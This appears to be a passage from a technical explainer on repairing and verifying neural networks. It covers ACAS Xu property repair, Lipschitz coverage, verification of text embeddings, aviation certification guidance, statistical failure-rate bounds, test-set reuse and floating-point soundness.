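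Tao and colleagues used all five properties that apply to this network (φ₁ to φ₄ and φ₈). They divided the properties' input regions into boxes with sides of 0.05, where each input has a range of about 1, and selected 24 boxes that contained violations. The repaired network had to satisfy the properties everywhere in these boxes and give a single advisory throughout each box.

APRNN repaired the whole boxes. PRDNN can't handle five-dimensional boxes, so it received 1,368 points sampled from them at a spacing of 0.016. In the table, a good point is one on which the original network met the requirement.

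| Repaired inputs | Tool | Other violations fixed | Good points broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 planes (φ₈ only) | PRDNN | 5,176 of 5,466 | 0 of 5,466 | 21 s |
| 1,368 points | PRDNN | 92.58% of 169,625 | 0.45% of 283,772,487 | 848 s |
| 24 boxes | APRNN | all 169,625 | 0.60% of 283,772,487 | 56 s |
| 27,600 simplices | APRNN | all, by proof | none, by proof | 102 s |

The first row comes from a different test, so its percentages aren't comparable with the others. The second and third rows use the same test sets. Repairing the sampled points left about 12,600 of the other violations unfixed, and the network still violated the requirement inside the 24 boxes. Repairing the full boxes removed every violation in the test set, but it created about 1.7 million new ones, compared with 1.3 million for the sampled points.

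This damage is easy to miss if one checks only the violations the repair was meant to remove. All 24 boxes contained faults, and nothing in the repair problem protected inputs outside them that the network already handled correctly.

### What the proof for all five properties covers

For the last repair, Tao and colleagues covered the input regions of all five properties, including the parts where the network already behaved correctly. They used 230 larger boxes, with sides of 0.13, and cut each one into 120 simplices.

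A square, for example, can be cut along its diagonal into two triangles, one where x₁ ≥ x₂ and one where x₁ ≤ x₂. In five dimensions, the same method gives 120 simplices, one for each possible order of the coordinates, and each simplex has six corners. Cutting the boxes helps because APRNN makes the network linear on each piece. A linear function of five inputs can take any values at the six corners of a simplex, but not at the 32 corners of a box.

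The repaired network provably satisfies all five properties. It also can't have broken any good points, in the sense used in the table, because the proof rules out violations inside the regions and the properties don't restrict the advisory outside them.

Tao and colleagues call the result "provably safe" and describe the repair as covering "the entire input space for each safety property". That space is much smaller than the network's operating envelope. Katz and colleagues defined φ₈ for all distances, but only for an intruder that is behind the aircraft within one eighth of the circle, flying almost parallel to it, with both speeds at 600 feet per second or more. As a share of the envelope's volume, this comes to

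1 × 0.125 × 0.032 × 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%. Properties φ₁ and φ₂ share a region that adds about 0.02%, and φ₃ and φ₄ add almost nothing. The proof therefore restricts the network's advisories on roughly 0.13% of the envelope. (Volume is not the same as importance. Some of these situations may be far more common or more dangerous than their volume suggests.)

Covering the whole envelope with boxes of the same size would take 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes, or 3.9 million simplices, about 140 times as many as in the actual repair. But someone would first have to specify which advisories are acceptable in the other 99.87% of the envelope. Tao and colleagues don't report how often the repaired network's advisories there differ from the original's.

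### When samples can cover a continuous range

Despite the failure of the 1,368 points, samples can prove something about the inputs between them if two numbers are known.

One is the margin g(x), which measures how far the output at x is from breaking the specification. The other is a limit L on how fast the margin can change:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

If the margin at a tested point is at least m, then at distance r it is still at least m − Lr, so it can't become negative until r exceeds m/L. Each tested point therefore covers every input within a radius of m/L, and if these neighbourhoods fill the region, the network is correct on all of it.

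Two tests are enough to prove that the two-unit network y = h₁ − 2h₂ satisfies y ≤ 1.2 for every x between 0.5 and 1.5. Its graph rises with slope 1 and then falls with slope −1, so its Lipschitz constant is L = 1. At x = 0.75 and x = 1.25 the output is 0.75, which is 0.45 below the limit. Since L = 1, the output stays within the limit for any x within 0.45 of either point. The first test therefore covers 0.3 to 1.2 and the second covers 0.8 to 1.7, which together include the whole range from 0.5 to 1.5.

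This depends on a good upper bound for L. A quick way to get one is to multiply the weights along each path through the network and add up the absolute values of the products. Here that gives 1 + 2 = 3, which is too high because it ignores that the two units partly cancel. With this bound, the radius shrinks to 0.15, and the two points no longer cover the inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, which include the peak. For large networks, quick bounds can be much too high, and finding the exact value takes a lot of computation.

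Some networks have a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change. SortNet's architecture, for example, ensures that the gap between two outputs changes by at most twice the largest change in any input. But a decoupled network whose output jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant L across the jump.

The number of inputs matters even more. Suppose L = 10, m = 0.5 and each input runs from 0 to 1. The radius is 0.05. If distance means the largest change in any single input, each tested point covers a box with sides of 0.1, so ten points are enough for one input and 10ᵈ for d inputs:

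| Inputs | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 100,000 |
| 784 (a small image) | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

No arrangement can use fewer points, since each box fills only 10⁻ᵈ of the volume. If L instead limits the change per unit of straight-line distance, the neighbourhoods are balls, which leave the corners of the grid cells uncovered. In five dimensions, a square grid then needs 23 points along each edge, or about 6.4 million in total.

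A computer can run a network as small as N₂,₉ on 100,000 inputs almost instantly, so the method is realistic for a system with five inputs, provided the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere on the grid. That condition often fails. If a classifier's envelope includes a continuous path from an input it calls A to one it calls B, then somewhere on the path its top two scores are equal and the margin is zero. No grid, however fine, can certify that the inputs around that point all get the same answer. Properties like φ₃ are easier because they forbid only one advisory, and the margin against that advisory can stay large throughout the region.

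A uniform grid also wastes computation where the margin is large. Some verifiers avoid this by splitting a region only where their bounds are too loose, which is one reason ProRepair needed at most 445 pieces for an ACAS Xu property.

### Images have no envelope that anyone can write down

The set of all possible 784-pixel images is easy to specify, because each pixel lies between 0 and 1. But nearly all of these images look like noise and have no right answer. The envelope that matters is something like "every photograph of a pedestrian that this camera could take", and nobody knows how to express that as inequalities on pixels.

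*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) notes that learning algorithms infer the intended behaviour from data. The training examples therefore have to take the place of the missing description.

An envelope can be written down for a few physical conditions. Suppose a program draws a runway from five numbers (distance, height, angle, brightness and fog). The program and the network together form one function with five inputs, and 100,000 drawings would cover it under the assumptions above. But L would have to hold for that combined function, and a small change in angle can alter many pixels abruptly at the edges of objects. The guarantee would also apply only to scenes the program can draw, which don't include a real runway with a puddle on it.

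### Verified regions for text

Text is discrete, but verification methods need a continuous space, so they work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from sentences. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies how far a proof about embeddings applies to actual sentences.

One example is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. People can phrase this question in countless ways, and proposed laws would require an honest answer to all of them. A verifier can prove that a classifier gives the right label throughout a small ball or box around the embedding of one known question. Such a region contains infinitely many points, but most don't correspond to any sentence.

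Casadio and colleagues therefore report two figures. *Verifiability* is the share of regions for which the proof succeeds. *Generalisability* measures whether the embeddings of sentences not used to build the regions fall inside the verified ones. To test this, they automatically generate new variations of the known sentences.

The two figures trade off against each other, because smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences. High dimensions make this worse. Suppose an embedding has 30 numbers, and each number for a new sentence has a 90% chance of falling within the box's limits, independently of the others. The chance that the sentence falls inside the box is then 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

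Casadio and colleagues got better results by building the regions from language instead of pure geometry:

1. Take a sentence and generate variations by changing characters, words or the entire phrasing.
2. Compute the embeddings of all the versions.
3. Enclose them in a box, rotated so that it fits more tightly.

The tightest shape would be the set of all weighted averages of the embeddings, but computing its faces is impractical in so many dimensions. The boxes were more verifiable and more generalisable than regions of a fixed shape around single sentences. Their size and their more precise shape each contributed to the improvement. Training the classifier on the worst points inside these boxes made more of them verifiable, and it worked better than adding the reworded sentences to the training data.

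Even a verified region that contains many sentences can include some that should be labeled differently. Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna rephrase a question about whether the speaker was human, and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If its embedding lies in the verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and recommend reporting how often it happens.

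Software could check, with little computation, whether each incoming message's embedding lies in a verified box. The operator would then know which messages the proof covers, but not whether the label proved for the box is right for them. The classifier would have no guarantee on any other message.

### Safe outputs and a safe aircraft

A collision depends on a sequence of advisories, so an aircraft can collide even if every single one meets the specification.

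Suppose an intruder is approaching head-on and will arrive in six seconds. The specification forbids the network to advise flying straight on. Each advisory to turn moves the aircraft 100 feet sideways, and the aircraft must be 300 feet from its original path to be safe. Suppose the network advises "left" when the aircraft is on or to the right of that path, and "right" when it is to the left. The aircraft then moves 100 feet left and 100 feet back, repeatedly. After six seconds it is back on its original path, even though every advisory met the specification.

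Designers of collision-avoidance systems anticipate this problem and include the previous advisory as an input. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, explain that this input is meant to keep advisories consistent and prevent them from oscillating. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory also determines which network runs next. If N₂,₉ advises "clear of conflict", a different network computes the next advisory, so a proof about N₂,₉ alone doesn't cover the rest of the encounter.

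A proof for the whole loop needs a model of how the situation changes from one moment to the next:

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, N(xₜ), wₜ)

Here xₜ is the state of both aircraft, N(xₜ) is the advisory and wₜ stands for everything the network doesn't control, such as the intruder's turns, the wind or a slow pilot. One way to prove safety is to find a set S of states with three properties:

- Every encounter starts in S.
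- No state in S is a collision.
- From any state in S, the advisory leads to another state in S, whatever w does within stated limits.

The aircraft then never leaves S, so it never collides, provided the model also rules out collisions between steps. Given such a set, the last condition becomes a specification for the network, which must choose an advisory at each state in S that keeps the aircraft in S. Region repair could in principle enforce this, and ReachECO, the tool for controllers with finitely many input cells, repairs control loops directly. Finding S is usually the hard part, and the proof is only as reliable as F and the limits on w.

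Requirements on single outputs can also be stricter than necessary, since a bad advisory may do no harm if the network corrects it a second later. Bak and Tran's simulated collisions are a different kind of evidence from a list of violated properties because they show complete sequences of decisions that end in a collision.

Repairing the network also changes the inputs it later receives. An aircraft that turns earlier will then be at different distances and angles from other aircraft, so test encounters recorded with the old network may no longer be representative.

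### What aviation guidance asks for

In the second issue of its machine learning guidance, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two levels of operating envelope. The *operational domain* describes the conditions in which the whole system should work. The *operational design domain* (ODD) refines these into more detailed conditions for the machine learning component. Developers use the ODD to choose training data and to monitor incoming data during operation.

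EASA also asks for *learning assurance*, a planned process for showing with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in learning. The component must meet its requirements and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA expects the evidence for one objective, DM-08, to include "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". Such tests would span the full domain without proving that every output in it is correct. The five-property repair of N₂,₉ offers a much stronger guarantee than testing, but it covers too little of the envelope to meet this objective by itself.

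How to define the domain and measure coverage is less clear. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA provides limited guidance on turning system-level assumptions into evidence about a component. MLEAP, EASA's research project on approving machine learning, found a notable lack of tools for checking whether data are complete and representative.

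Most of the rules are still in preparation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it says respond to the EU's AI Act. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to the comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

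The 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them. An unmanned aircraft that carries out avoidance manoeuvres on its own would probably count as "advanced automation", which EASA (2026) added in a draft third issue of the guidance, open for comments until August. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants where the boundaries of the operational domain lie, whether their evidence includes abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they will detect a decline in performance after deployment.

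The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for developing and assuring aviation systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Stefani and colleagues tried out one way of measuring coverage on VerticalCAS, a related system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. They divided its five inputs into bins:

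| Input | Bins |
|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 |

This gives 55,296,000 combinations. They then merged all the bins for the intruder's vertical speed, and all those for the previous advisory, which left 192,000. Next, they removed encounters in which the aircraft were too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. With an own vertical speed of at most 3,200 feet per minute and an intruder in level flight, the greatest altitude difference that still matters is

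100 + 53.3 × (seconds left) feet

up to the domain's limit of 1,500 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart. Of the remaining 76,416 combinations, their existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier work, covered only 2,001, or 2.62%. The data came from simulations that nobody had designed for coverage, and the method lists the missing combinations so that engineers can test them next.

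A combination counts as covered after a single test. Stefani and colleagues stress that such coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because the network may behave badly elsewhere in the same bin. A limit on how fast the margin changes could rule that out, if m/L is large enough for the guarantee from one test to extend across the whole bin.

Merging combinations is a bigger concern. Each remaining combination stands for 32 × 9 = 288 of the original ones, so a data set could reach 100% coverage by testing one in 288. The previous advisory can change what the system advises next, even when the positions and speeds are identical. Removing diverging encounters is also risky, because a wrong advisory can send two aircraft that are moving apart back towards each other.

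## Estimating the failure rate from random tests

A grid of test points can cover the operating envelope of a network with five inputs, but not one with 784. When the envelope is too large to cover, random tests can still put an upper bound on how often the network fails, though they can't show that it never fails.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Let p be the share of inputs in use on which the network fails, and suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution. The network passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound comes from finding the failure rate at which such a clean run has only a 5% chance:

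(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A higher failure rate would make a run without failures even less likely. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not this particular network. Any network that fails more than 0.1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if one test fails and 6.3 if two fail.

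A faulty network can easily pass every random test. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) checked small networks on every possible input. One network that counts symbols in short lists failed on 42 of 335,922 inputs, all of them lists in which one symbol occurred six or seven times. A random test of 3,000 of these inputs would have a 69% chance of missing every failure. The bound would still be correct, because the true failure rate is only 0.0125%.

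For a target of one failure in a billion, 3/n must be at most 10⁻⁹, so n must be at least three billion tests, all without a failure. Ray and Thakkar (2026) make this calculation for ordinary software in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*. Running that many tests on a small network is practical if a program can check the answers, as with the ACAS Xu properties. Photographs, however, need human labels. One person would need 190 years without a break to label three billion photographs at two seconds each, the rate assumed in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019).

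The tests also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one car journey show much the same road in the same weather, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calls it infeasible to demonstrate extreme reliability in autonomous vehicles by operational testing alone. Bayesian inference can combine the test results with other evidence, but that evidence would have to justify very strong confidence in the vehicle's reliability before the tests begin.

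### Why the repair set can't be the test set

The derivation assumes that the test inputs are random and that the network was final before anyone drew them. A repair set breaks both assumptions. It consists of inputs the network failed on, so it doesn't represent normal use. The repair then fits the weights to those inputs, so the network passes every one with probability 1, whatever its failure rate elsewhere.

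Suppose a network fails on 5% of photographs, and a lookup table stores the right answers for 3,000 of those failures. The combined system passes when tested on those 3,000, so the formula would put its failure rate at 0.1% or less, but it still fails on 5% of new photographs. Choosing the 3,000 photographs at random would make them a representative sample, but the system would still be tested on answers it had stored.

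Failures can become more common overall even as the repaired examples improve. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* describes this result in a sorting task with 19,530 possible inputs. Retraining corrected all five lists of six identical symbols in every network tested but increased the total number of failures, probably because repeated copies of difficult examples replaced other training inputs. One later attempt succeeded, but it was the best of about 30, and the paper doesn't present it as evidence of a reliable repair.

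### Reusing a test set

If a repaired network fails its test, the natural next step is to add the failed inputs to the repair set. Those inputs can then no longer serve as tests, for the reasons above. Reusing a test set can bias the estimated failure rate even if the repair team never sees which inputs failed.

Suppose a team makes 20 repaired networks, each with a failure rate of 0.1%, and tests them all on the same 3,000 inputs. Each network has a 5% chance of passing every test. If the networks fail on unrelated inputs, the chance that at least one passes every test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team will naturally choose a network that passed every test, so its result is weak evidence of a low failure rate.

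The correction is to allow each test a smaller chance of error, so that the chances add up to at most 5%. How much smaller depends on what the team learns between rounds. If it stops at the first pass, every earlier result must have been "fail", so its choices are the same as if it had planned all H networks in advance, and Renggli and colleagues divide the 5% by H. If it learns every result and continues after a pass, there are up to 2ᴴ possible sequences of results, each of which could lead to a different network, so they divide by 2ᴴ.

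For a failure rate of at most 0.1% and up to ten rounds, this gives:

| Procedure | Chance of error allowed per test | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One network, tested once | 5% | 3,000 |
| Same inputs, stop at the first pass | 0.5% | 5,300 |
| Same inputs, every result released | 0.005% | 9,900 |
| New inputs in every round | 0.5% | up to 53,000 |

Only the last procedure lets the team repair the failures that its tests find. A less demanding alternative is to keep two sets. In *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019), developers can study every error in one set, while the other stays hidden and gives them only a rough signal. The system prompts them for a new hidden set once it can no longer guarantee the signal's accuracy.

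*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the error can get. The researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new examples. They then built a classifier from 500 measurements that happened to correlate with the label in both sets, and its accuracy on the test set was over 63%. Their remedy is to give the analyst access to the test set only through a program. When the training and test results agree, the program reports only that they agree. Otherwise, it reports the test result with random noise added.

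Reusing test sets has done less harm on standard benchmarks. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites researchers who collected new test photographs for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy was generally lower on the new photographs, but networks that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, and the researchers found little or no sign of overfitting from reuse. These results are only mildly reassuring for repair, because repair works directly on particular failures. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) points out that how people use a test set matters as well as how often they use it.

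A tester can make a similar mistake with a single network by watching the results and stopping when they look good. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Ray and Thakkar use wider intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once, so the tester may stop at any time.

### Proving one part and testing the rest

Proofs can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a safety monitor whose input is a whole number, with small numbers much more common than large ones. A solver proves that the program is correct for every input below 50, and those inputs make up 99.43% of use. The solver can't decide the remaining cases, so the tester draws inputs only from those.

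Let w be the probability of the untested and unproved region, here 0.0057, and let q be the failure rate inside it. The overall failure rate is wq. After n clean tests inside the region, q is at most about 3/n, so the overall rate is at most

3w/n

A target failure rate of one in a billion now takes about 17 million tests instead of three billion. But the tester has to know w and draw inputs from the region in the same proportions as they occur in use.

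Combining the methods isn't always better. On 126 small benchmark programs, Ray and Thakkar's tool found the exact rate for 59, which sampling alone can't do. But its typical margin of error was 0.003, compared with 0.0005 for plain sampling.

For neural networks, it is hard to prove enough of the input space to save many tests. If aircraft encounters were spread evenly over the ACAS Xu envelope, the five-property proof for N₂,₉ would leave w at 0.9987 and save about one test in 800. Proofs for small boxes around known photographs help even less, because a new photograph almost never matches an old one to within 2/255 at every pixel.

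If the input distribution is known exactly, sampling may not be needed as evidence. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into provably safe and provably unsafe regions and adds up their probabilities. Samples help the method find the boundary between these regions, but the resulting range for the probability of a safe output is guaranteed.

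Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, apply verified regions to generalisation bounds, which limit how far a network's true error can exceed its error on a sample. For a network that is final before testing, a standard bound with m tests is

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

and it fails with probability at most δ. With 100 tests and δ = 0.05, the added term is 12.2 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many tests.

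Now suppose a verifier has proved the network correct on a region with probability P. All errors lie outside the region, so the true error is 1 − P times the error there. If all 100 tests come from outside, the bound becomes

true error ≤ (1 − P) × (test error outside + 0.122)

The bound tightens in proportion to the probability that the region holds.

Walker and Lomuscio instead draw the tests from the whole distribution. For 100 tests with a 5% error rate, they calculate that a verified region with P = 0.21 halves the chance that the bound fails, from 5% to 2.5%. They list the same P for halving the bound itself, but their formula lowers it only from 12.2 points to 11.1.

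The derivation also ignores random variation in how many tests land in the verified region, which can make the formula too optimistic. For a network that is right on a verified half of its inputs and wrong on the other half, the formula gives at most a 7 in a million chance that 100 tests understate the error by more than 20 percentage points. The true chance is 16 in a million. Testing only outside the verified region avoids this problem.

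Either way, the choice of region must not depend on the test inputs, and estimating P requires a separate sample. If 230 of 1,000 random inputs fall inside the region, P is at least about 0.21 with 95% confidence. Since this bound could be wrong too, the overall confidence falls to about 90%.

### How much one training example matters

A verifier can also examine the training procedure instead of the finished network. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use such a verifier in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* to put an upper bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new data and on its training data.

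The analysis starts from algorithmic stability, which measures how much the loss can change when one training example is swapped for another. Suppose we train one network on the original data and another with a new example z replacing one of the original examples. Only the second network has trained on z. Because all the examples come from the same distribution, the difference between the two networks' losses on z, averaged over all such swaps, equals the expected gap between the loss on new examples and the loss on training data. If no swap can change the loss by more than ε, this expected gap is at most ε.

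A procedure that predicts the average of n training values between 0 and 1 is very stable, because replacing one value changes the prediction by at most 1/n. A lookup table is as unstable as possible, because its loss on an example can depend entirely on whether the table contains that example.

For neural networks, earlier bounds on ε relied on assumptions about the loss and the training procedure. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compute a bound with Abstract Gradient Training. At every training step, this method calculates an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could have had if up to k training examples had been different.

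Suppose each training step limits the gradients of 500 examples to between −0.1 and 0.1, averages them, and multiplies the average by 0.05. Swapping one example can then move a weight by at most 0.05 × 0.2/500 = 0.00002 in the first step. In later steps, the uncertain weights also make the other examples' gradients uncertain, so the intervals can widen faster. Interval bound propagation then turns the weight intervals into a range of possible losses on each input.

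So far this covers only data sets close to the one actually used, whereas the expected gap is an average over all the data sets that could have been drawn. Let Uₖ be a limit on the effect of one further swap in any data set that differs from the real one in at most k examples. The method discounts distant data sets and takes the largest result:

B = the maximum over k of Uₖ × e^(−βk)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gap is then at most

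B × exp(β√((n/2) ln(1/δ)) + nβ²/8)

The usual choice is β = 1/√n, which makes the second factor about 3.9 at 95% confidence for any n. With 500 training examples, a data set that differs in 22 of them gets about 37% of its full weight.

The largest models in the experiments were Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker left these language models unchanged and trained a small classification head, with 16 hidden units, on their embeddings to recognise hate speech in tweets. With 500 training examples and 100 training steps, computing the bound from 100 values of k took about two seconds. They allowed a 5% chance of error for the training sample and another 5% for the validation sample, which gives 90% confidence overall.

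The reported bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound ones, but those are often too loose to be useful, so the new bounds may still be large. Stricter limits on the gradients made the bounds tighter, and extra layers made them looser. In a test on artificial data, one popular numerical estimate looked tighter but repeatedly fell below the true gap, so it wasn't a valid bound.

The main theorem bounds an average over training samples, so the network someone actually trained may have a larger gap, and nothing limits its loss on the worst input. A version for the actual network multiplies the largest certified change in loss by about 56 when n = 500, then adds a second term. Testing one finished head on the 500 validation tweets is a simpler way to judge it. By the standard bound, its true error rate would exceed the measured one by at most 5.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

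The theorem also requires the training examples to be independent random draws. A repair set made up of known failures doesn't qualify.

### When the inputs change

All these estimates assume that future inputs come from the tested distribution. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A test on 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of about 94%, and a test on 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure about 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. A tester could correct either result by weighting the two groups, but would need to know the ratio.

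Rare failures are more sensitive to changes in the input distribution. Suppose a network always fails in fog and never otherwise, and fog makes up 0.02% of the tested distribution. The network has a 55% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, and the resulting upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate is correct for that distribution. At an airport where 10% of the images are foggy, the same network fails 10% of the time.

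A weaker guarantee still holds if there is a known limit on how much the inputs change between testing and use. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate is at most c times the old bound. With c = 10, for example, 3,000 tests without a failure give a bound of 1% instead of 0.1%. If some conditions in use could not have occurred in the tests, there is no such c and no bound. Certificates for fog or blur can fill this gap only for changes that someone has described in advance.

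A proof for a region remains valid if inputs start to fall outside that region more often, but the bound on the overall failure rate rises. If numbers of 50 and above became ten times as common in the safety monitor's input, the proof for smaller numbers would still hold, and the bound would be ten times as high.

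## Rounding errors, later changes and planted errors

A proof applies only to the network that the verifier analysed. The network in use may give slightly different outputs because the hardware rounds its sums, or because someone has compressed or retrained the network since the proof. If the network came from someone else, they may also have planted errors in it.

### Exact proofs and rounded sums

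Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits: 24 in single precision and 53 in double precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the effect with this sum:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, and double precision gives 1 too. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so the result is 0. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in single precision. The order in which a network adds its products depends on the hardware and software, and it can change with the number of inputs processed at once.

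Most verifiers prove facts about the network as computed with exact arithmetic. They often account carefully for rounding in their own calculations, but that doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers that work normally under some combinations of numerical precision and order of operations but fail under others. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled them one at a time.

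The eight verifiers tested included β-CROWN, which the winner of the 2026 competition builds on. All eight missed the hidden behaviour in a network sensitive to precision. They also missed it in the hardest of three networks sensitive to order, although none of the environments tested triggered the behaviour in that network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding to show that two verifiers were unsound.

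These networks were built to fail, so Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether ordinary networks have the same problem. The paper examines a certifier that calculates exactly and has been formally proved correct. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, which are far too small to matter. A search at the usual radii found none.

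Murray then altered the MNIST network so that very large intermediate values cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in practice. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classifies differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total. So rounding seems to be a minor risk in an ordinary network but a serious one in a network from an untrusted source.

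### How large the margin has to be

A margin can protect a listed point from rounding. Suppose a score is the sum of n products, and S is the total of their sizes, ignoring signs. Rounding then changes the score by at most about

n × u × S

where u is the largest relative error in one operation. It is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻¹¹ in half precision. Murray uses an exact version of this rule, which holds for every order of addition.

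Take two competing scores, each with 100 products:

| Precision | S | Largest error per score | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 50 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Half | 50 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Single | 50,000,000 | 300 | 600 |

A margin of 0.001 is enough in the first case and far too small in the other two. The last row resembles Murray's altered networks, whose margins look normal even though their intermediate values are enormous.

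Errors from earlier layers come on top of this, so Murray carries a bound forward layer by layer. To certify every input within a distance ε, the new check requires

computed margin > Lε + E₁ + E₂

Here L limits how fast the exact margin can change, E₁ bounds the rounding error at the centre, and E₂ bounds it anywhere in the region. The check takes milliseconds per input. It rejected every certificate that Murray's search had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones except on CIFAR-10. In half precision, the bounds are too large to be useful.

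PRDNN's decoupled networks need a second margin because a tiny rounding error in the activation channel can put the output on the wrong side of a jump. In the earlier example, the output just above x = 1 is about −0.47, but it becomes −1.6 if rounding leaves the second unit switched off. At each listed point, every unit's sum in the activation channel should therefore be further from zero than its rounding error, unless the output is acceptable on both sides of the jump.

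The most direct check on a finite list is to run the deployed network on it, using the same hardware and batch sizes as in normal use. This covers only the orders of addition that occur during the test. Software can force a fixed order, but *TAO* (2025) notes that this slows the network and takes engineering effort.

Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems. In the simplest configuration, CBMC gave the most answers, 492, but 121 of them were false alarms. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 problems.

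### When the network changes after repair

Companies often compress a network before they deploy it. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits, and pruning removes weights that seem unimportant. Either step produces a new network, and so does further fine-tuning.

APRNN's repair of the small example network shows how little it takes to break a guarantee. For positive x, the repaired network computes

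y = max(2.2x − 1.1, 0) − 1.6x

The output is −0.8 at x = 0.5 and −0.2 at x = 1.5, exactly at the limits of the permitted ranges. Rounding the three numbers to the nearest quarter changes them to 2.25, 1 and 1.5. The outputs become −0.625 and 0.125, and both break the specification.

There is little reason to reuse the old proof for a list of points, because running the new network on all of them is quick. It is also better to compress the network before repairing it, as Papusha and colleagues did when they rounded theirs before solving for new biases. If the repair comes from a linear program, its solution may need rounding too, and the margin has to allow for that.

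Region proofs can take hours, so reuse is more attractive there. An old proof's division into cases can be reused after the weights change, but facts it states about the old weights may no longer hold. For example, to prove that y = h₁ − 2h₂ stays at or below 1.2 between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, the verifier considered separately the cases in which the second unit is on and off. If fine-tuning then raises the weight into that unit from 1 to 1.05, the same two cases still cover every possibility, and the new maximum of y is about 0.95. But the old proof also used the fact that the unit is off for every x below 1, which is now false because the unit switches on at about x = 0.95.

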